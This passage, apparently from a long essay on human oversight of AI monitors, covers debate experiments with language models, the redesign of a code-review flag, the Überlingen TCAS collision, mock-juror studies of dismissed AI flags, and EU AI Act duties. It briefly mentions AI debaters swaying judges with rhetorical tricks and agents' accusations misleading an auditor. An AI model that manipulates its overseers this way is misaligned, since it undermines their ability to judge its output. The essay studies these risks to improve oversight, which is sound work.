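Showing the case for the other answer is a more direct remedy. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people consulted GPT-3.5 about similar questions. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. They moved less toward the AI's preferred answer and were right more often when the AI was wrong. But their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

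Two-sided argument did better than one-sided argument in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite claims about little-known technologies, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever been in service. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% after. When a single AI argued for one randomly chosen side, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate is modest, because guessing would have scored 50% and the researchers had deliberately included many people who started with false beliefs.

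In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, opposing reports neither helped nor harmed, and the researchers suspect that raters may have ignored them. In both this experiment and Recchia's, two-sided argument reduced the influence of the AI's own verdict. This is useful when the verdict is often wrong, but it weakens a usually reliable signal when the verdict is usually right, so the formula for hiding a conclusion applies here too. Persuasive writing is another risk. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved people's verdicts toward whichever side used them, whether or not it was right.

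### The flag at line 142, shown badly and well

These results suggest how to rewrite the flag that the developer received. In this invented version, a bad flag appears as soon as she opens the change:

> Line 142 has an important security flaw. Session renewal is vulnerable to a race condition with logout, a well-known type of concurrency defect that violates secure session management practice. Confidence is 94%, and the recommendation is not to merge.

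A better flag appears after she has read the change and recorded whether she would merge it:

> This note is from the AI reviewer. Of its last 50 notes about timing, 35 were wrong, usually because the server already kept the two requests from running at the same time. Line 142 saves a renewed session, and line 167 deletes the session when the user logs out. The reviewer found nothing that makes one wait for the other. The agent that wrote the change cites line 12 of the server settings, which it says makes the server handle each user's requests one at a time. The attached test starts a renewal and a logout together 1,000 times and counts the sessions that stay open. It needs the test server, which the reviewer can't use. If a session stays open, the next person at a shared computer could get into the account.

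The second flag appears only after the developer gives her verdict, so the team learns what she thought without the monitor. Her verdict is also hidden from the monitor, because GPT-4's diagnoses shifted toward the doctors' when it could see them. The first line names the source and its usual mistake, as the summary in Strasbourg did. It also gives the number of wrong notes instead of right ones, the wording that worked better in Vicente and Matute's research.

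The revised note leaves out the words "security flaw" and the recommendation because only 30% of this monitor's notes about timing are right, far below the accuracy at which Arslan's auditor did better with the conclusion than without it. It quotes the two lines of code instead, since quotations helped DeepMind's raters without misleading them. It also leaves out the confidence score. The team can still use the score to decide which notes reach her if it has checked the monitor's scores against real outcomes. A score of 94% should fail that check when the monitor is wrong 70% of the time.

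The agent's reply gives her a reason to doubt the flag, as the two-sided arguments did for the people who consulted GPT-3.5. Both sides point to specific lines, so she has less rhetoric to judge. The test can count against the flag as well as for it, which addresses the mistake the freelancers made. She should still read the test before she trusts it, because it may repeat the monitor's mistake. For example, if the test server lacks the setting on line 12, the test could leave sessions open that the real server would close.

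The last line replaces the "Important" label. None of these experiments tested severity labels, but she needs to know how much harm a miss would cause to decide how much evidence is enough.

Nobody has tested this combination on developers. A team could test it by showing each version to a random half of its developers, mixing flags it already knows are right or wrong in with the real ones. It should count the right flags each group accepts and the wrong ones each group dismisses, then repeat the test once the developers have had practice. The team may also need different displays for different flags. For example, if nine in ten of the monitor's flags about exposed passwords are right, developers will probably do better when those flags open with the verdict.

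## Who is responsible when the systems conflict

Even when a team displays its flags well, the developer at line 142 will sometimes misjudge one. If she dismisses a correct flag and a stranger at a shared computer gets into a customer's account, the customer could blame her, her employer, the company that made the monitor or the company that made the agent. Who she expects to be blamed may affect how she treats the next flag.

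### Four possible outcomes

| | She follows the flag | She dismisses the flag |
|---|---|---|
| The flag is right | The fault never reaches customers. Her employer may complain to the agent's maker about the code. | The fault harms customers. She, her employer and both makers may have to answer for it. |
| The flag is wrong | A sound change waits. Her employer bears the cost and may complain to the monitor's maker. | Nothing goes wrong, and nobody asks who was responsible. |

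A correct flag that the reviewer dismisses is the only outcome likely to leave both a victim and a record that someone was warned. All four parties may have contributed. The agent's maker supplied the system that introduced the fault. The monitor may have described the fault badly, or its maker may not have disclosed how often its flags are wrong. The reviewer's employer may have given her two minutes for a check that takes twenty. But the record shows the reviewer's part most clearly, because it contains the flag and her decision to dismiss it.

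### When a warning and a controller gave opposite orders

The aviation industry has had to decide whether pilots should obey a machine's warning or a person's order when the two conflict. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet, near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes the sequence of events.

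| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and the Boeing's crew obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent while the controller is busy at another screen |
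| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller was working alone at two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert. It had also disabled his telephones, so a German controller who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

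Each crew was following its own training. In the Tupolev's manual, the controller's instructions were the most important protection and TCAS was an additional aid, while the Boeing's operator told its pilots to obey TCAS. The maker of TCAS described the system in its guide as a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow it when it conflicted with a controller's instructions.

Mixing the two rules was more dangerous than following either one alone. The FAA concludes that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. If both had obeyed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev would probably have passed about 1,100 feet below it. A company where some developers treat a monitor's flags as binding and others treat them as advice could have a similar problem when developers from both groups work on connected parts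 of a program.

### Making the warning binding

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets common standards for flying, adopted clearer rules in March 2003 that took effect that November. The British version, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the warning immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. It forbids them from ever manoeuvring in the opposite direction.

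The rule also transfers responsibility. Once a pilot reports a warning, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path. The controller is no longer responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others that its manoeuvre affects, and resumes that duty only when the crew returns to the controller's instructions. A company that makes a monitor's flags binding should similarly stop holding developers responsible for the delays that wrong flags cause.

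Several conditions make a binding warning workable in the air. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, the warning usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. Pilots can't reliably judge in that time whether the warning is necessary, and an aircraft they see through the window may not be the one that triggered it. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their instructions so that one climbs and the other descends. The rules also set out the main exceptions in advance, giving precedence to warnings about a stall, wind shear or nearby ground.

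Obeying a warning also causes little disruption. The manufacturer's original guidance for the Boeing gave a typical deviation of only 300 to 500 feet. In more than two-thirds of European cases, the aircraft still have the required separation when the warning comes. Pilots should therefore obey even if many of the warnings prove unnecessary.

Line 142 meets few of these conditions, because the developer can hold back the change while she runs a test. An agent's command to delete a database comes closer to meeting them, because the command could do the damage in seconds and holding it briefly would cause little harm.

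### How often pilots obey

A clear rule hasn't produced full compliance. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) used radar data from more than nine million flight hours over Europe and found 1,373 instructions to pilots, one for every 6,567 flight hours. Of the first instructions that lasted long enough to assess, pilots had correctly followed 38% after eight seconds. In another 34% of these cases, the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction.

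Part of that result came from the scoring. An aircraft that is climbing fast when the instruction to descend arrives needs time to start descending. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* describes an updated study with a second scoring method that allows for that delay. By that method, pilots followed 55% of the instructions, and only 1% of the aircraft moved the opposite way. Most of the other responses were too weak or too strong.

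Pilots' own accounts are more favourable. The *TCAS RA Survey* estimated that crews fail to follow about 11% of warnings. The most common reason, in 45% of those cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. The survey and the radar study count failures differently, but a company that relied on its developers' memories could also underestimate how often they depart from its rules.

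EUROCONTROL calls pilots' responses the most important factor in how well the system performs. In its models, the collision avoidance logic reduces the risk of a collision about twentyfold. Airbus has made compliance less dependent on the pilot by letting the autopilot fly the avoidance manoeuvre on all its A350s and A380s and many of its smaller aircraft.

### Whom the investigators blamed

The German investigators named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against TCAS as the two immediate causes of the collision. They also listed contradictory rules and the acceptance by Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, of a single controller at night. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes Skyguide as the party their report criticised most widely. Skyguide acknowledged that it had not run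 its controller training and safety management properly.

The investigation therefore found fault with the people who made the decisions, their employer and the TCAS maker's instructions. Headlines can leave out some of this blame. The title of Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* mentions only individuals, although the article says that Skyguide was also partly to blame.

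### What mock jurors thought of a dismissed flag

A court usually has to decide whether a particular defendant is liable, and an AI's correct flag can make that defendant look worse. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 American adults judged two invented lawsuits. One involved a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and the other a radiologist who had missed a chest abnormality in a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. More exact percentages for the brain case come from AZmed, which sells AI for radiology.

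| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the case didn't mention AI | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| It also missed the bleed, and a stated share of its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| It flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| It flagged the bleed, and half of its flags are wrong | 48.8% |

The share of participants who sided with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI had flagged the bleed than when the case didn't mention AI. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were wrong removed the whole increase. Similarly, in the chest case, 78.7% sided against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the abnormality, compared with 63.5% when it had missed it.

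The participants read short descriptions, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another. In every version, the radiologist had missed a real problem. The experiment therefore measures the penalty for dismissing a correct flag, but not whether jurors would punish a radiologist who followed an incorrect one and ordered a harmful test.

Hospitals have a reason to record their monitors' mistakes because error rates can influence jurors. Many of the screening systems in earlier sections were right far less than half the time when they flagged a case that the human readers had passed, so a defence lawyer could often tell jurors that fewer than 50% of such flags were correct. Nobody has shown that a figure below 50% would persuade jurors more than 50% does.

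How the radiologist works may matter too. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a second experiment, in which 282 people read about a similar lawsuit. According to Penn State, the results show that people's judgements of fault depend on the context in which the radiologist uses AI.

### Following flags for self-protection

The threshold formula shows how legal risk could change a radiologist's decision. If missing a bleed is 50 times as bad as ordering a needless test, she should order the test whenever the chance of a bleed is above about 2.0%. If the AI's flag makes a miss 30% worse for her, in line with the rise from 56% to 72.9%, her threshold drops to about 1.5%. The flag's legal risk would then change her decision only when the chance of a bleed is between about 1.5% and 2.0%, which is a narrow range.

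A larger distortion arises if other people bear the burden of the test. The patient has the anxiety and discomfort, and Penn State quotes a researcher who points out that follow-up tests also raise healthcare costs for everyone. If she feels only a tenth of the harm of a needless test but all the harm of a miss, her threshold drops to about 0.2%, even without an extra penalty from jurors. She would then follow many flags she believes are wrong, so in practice the flags would override her even if the hospital describes them as advice.

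This is one reason radiologists in the earlier surveys felt legally exposed when they went against an AI. An employer can reduce this pressure to follow the AI, and the pressure on a developer with a deadline to ignore a flag, by judging people on what they knew when they decided rather than on how the case turned out. What they knew includes the monitor's record on that type of flag.

### Blame without control

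The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the nearest human operator takes the blame, the technology and the organisations behind it are protected.

The developer at line 142 can refuse the change, so she has some control. But if her employer expects her to clear thirty flags an hour, she can't examine each one properly, and she may have no power to change the quota. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of human control.

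Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues more broadly against relying on human overseers. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms, 20 of which restrict decisions made solely by machine. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame to front-line staff.

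Green doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would put the burden of proof on the agency before anyone is harmed, instead of on an employee afterwards.

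Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that lawmakers often add a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness without considering that the combination will have problems of its own. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". But their remedy is to specify what the person is for and to regulate the whole arrangement of people and machines.

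"Humans in the Loop" distinguishes nine roles for a person overseeing an automated system. The person may be there to correct errors, keep things running when the system fails, slow a process down, treat someone with dignity, or be accountable. These roles need different support. A developer who must catch errors needs time, tests and the monitor's error rates. A developer who is there only to be accountable may be able to sign off a change without any of these, so she could easily become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

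Crootof and colleagues point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have dealt more successfully with such combinations. TCAS partly supports their view. Regulators gave pilots one task, trained them for it and told controllers not to intervene, yet only about 55% of responses were correct, even by the more lenient method. Specifying a role therefore doesn't show that people can perform it, so Green's demand for evidence applies even to a well-designed role.

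### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties on organisations, not on the individual employees who oversee a system. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, education and migration control. A monitor inside a system that ranks job applicants could therefore count as high-risk, while a tool that checks a website's login code usually would not.

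Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the article generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This resembles acting only when both readers agree.

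Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the maker's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that left a recruiter no time to question the system's rankings would find it hard to claim it had provided that support.

The Act originally required these duties to start on 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Separate duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

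The Act also addresses products that contain another company's model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that the company building the high-risk product is responsible for its compliance, but may not be able to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. The organisation using the product may then struggle to oversee it, even though that organisation has its own duties under Article 26.

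These rules settle who must prepare for mistakes, but they do not always settle who must compensate the customer. If the monitor and the monitored system run on the same model, the model's maker may also have contributed to both the fault and the monitor's failure to catch it.

### Finding the faulty system in a chain

To divide responsibility between the systems' makers, someone first has to establish which system went wrong. Suppose one agent misreads a request, a second writes code based on that misreading, and a monitor approves the code. The fault is visible in the second agent's code, but the first agent introduced it.

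AI systems can't yet trace such faults reliably. Even without the agents' accusations to mislead it, Arslan's auditor found the faulty step only about half the time. Such an auditor can suggest where to look first, but a company shouldn't use its verdict to decide which supplier has to pay.

A stronger method is to repeat the work with one step corrected and see whether the failure disappears. To do this, the company needs saved copies of what each system received and produced. It also has to run the original and corrected versions several times each, because a language model may respond differently each time.

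Even a successful test may identify more than one cause. At Überlingen, an earlier instruction from the controller, a working telephone or compliance with TCAS could each have prevented the collision. In the software example, the failure might not have happened if the first agent had read the request correctly or the monitor had caught the mistake. How much each maker owes then depends on what it had promised and what it could reasonably have prevented, which a test of causes can't determine.

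### Logs and written reasons

A log of every flag and decision is the easiest record to keep, because software can create it automatically. Article 12 of the AI Act requires such logs for high-risk systems. A log can show that the developer saw a flag and dismissed it, but not why. To record why, an employer could require the developer to give reasons for dismissing flags, accepting them, or both.

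The 2,093 flags in the worked example show how different the burdens are.

| Duty | Reasons to write | Time at one minute each | Mistakes among those decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log decisions only | 0 | None | – |
| Explain every dismissal | 1,917 | 32 hours | 19 harmful commands run |
| Explain every acceptance | 176 | 3 hours | 100 sound commands blocked |

If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, mistaken dismissals do far more total harm than mistaken acceptances, equivalent to 950 false alarms against 100. But each written reason covers about the same amount of harm, roughly half a false alarm, whether it explains a dismissal or an acceptance. Explaining acceptances is therefore not a waste of time, even though an employer worried about lawsuits would probably think first of dismissals.

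In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people avoided whichever response took more effort. Requiring people to explain only dismissals would make it easier to follow a flag than to reject it, which adds to the pressure on a radiologist who fears a lawsuit. Requiring them to explain only acceptances would discourage them from following flags, including correct ones. Asking for a short reason in both cases should reduce the imbalance, but it takes the most time, and people in a hurry may write stock phrases.

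A written reason can protect the person who gives it. If the developer notes that line 12 of the server settings handles requests one at a time, her employer can later see that she checked something specific, even if she was wrong. Writing only "false alarm" would protect her much less. Reasons for accepting a flag also matter to the people it affects. Punzi and colleagues note that the Act gives people affected by a high-risk system a right to a meaningful explanation from the organisation that used the system. A recruiter who rejects an applicant because of a flag would need a better explanation than the flag itself.

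In aviation, pilots mainly have to report the warnings they follow. If following a TCAS warning means departing from the controller's instructions, the crew must tell the controller as soon as its workload allows, because the controller needs to know who is managing the danger. Radar and flight recorders can reveal when a crew didn't follow a warning, so investigators don't have to rely on the crew to admit it.

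How long a company keeps its records also affects who can defend themselves. Article 26 requires organisations to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Many of the cancers in the London screening study were found only years after the mammogram, and software faults can also go unnoticed for a long time. If the company has deleted the log by the time a fault is found, the developer may no longer be able to show what the monitor reported to her.
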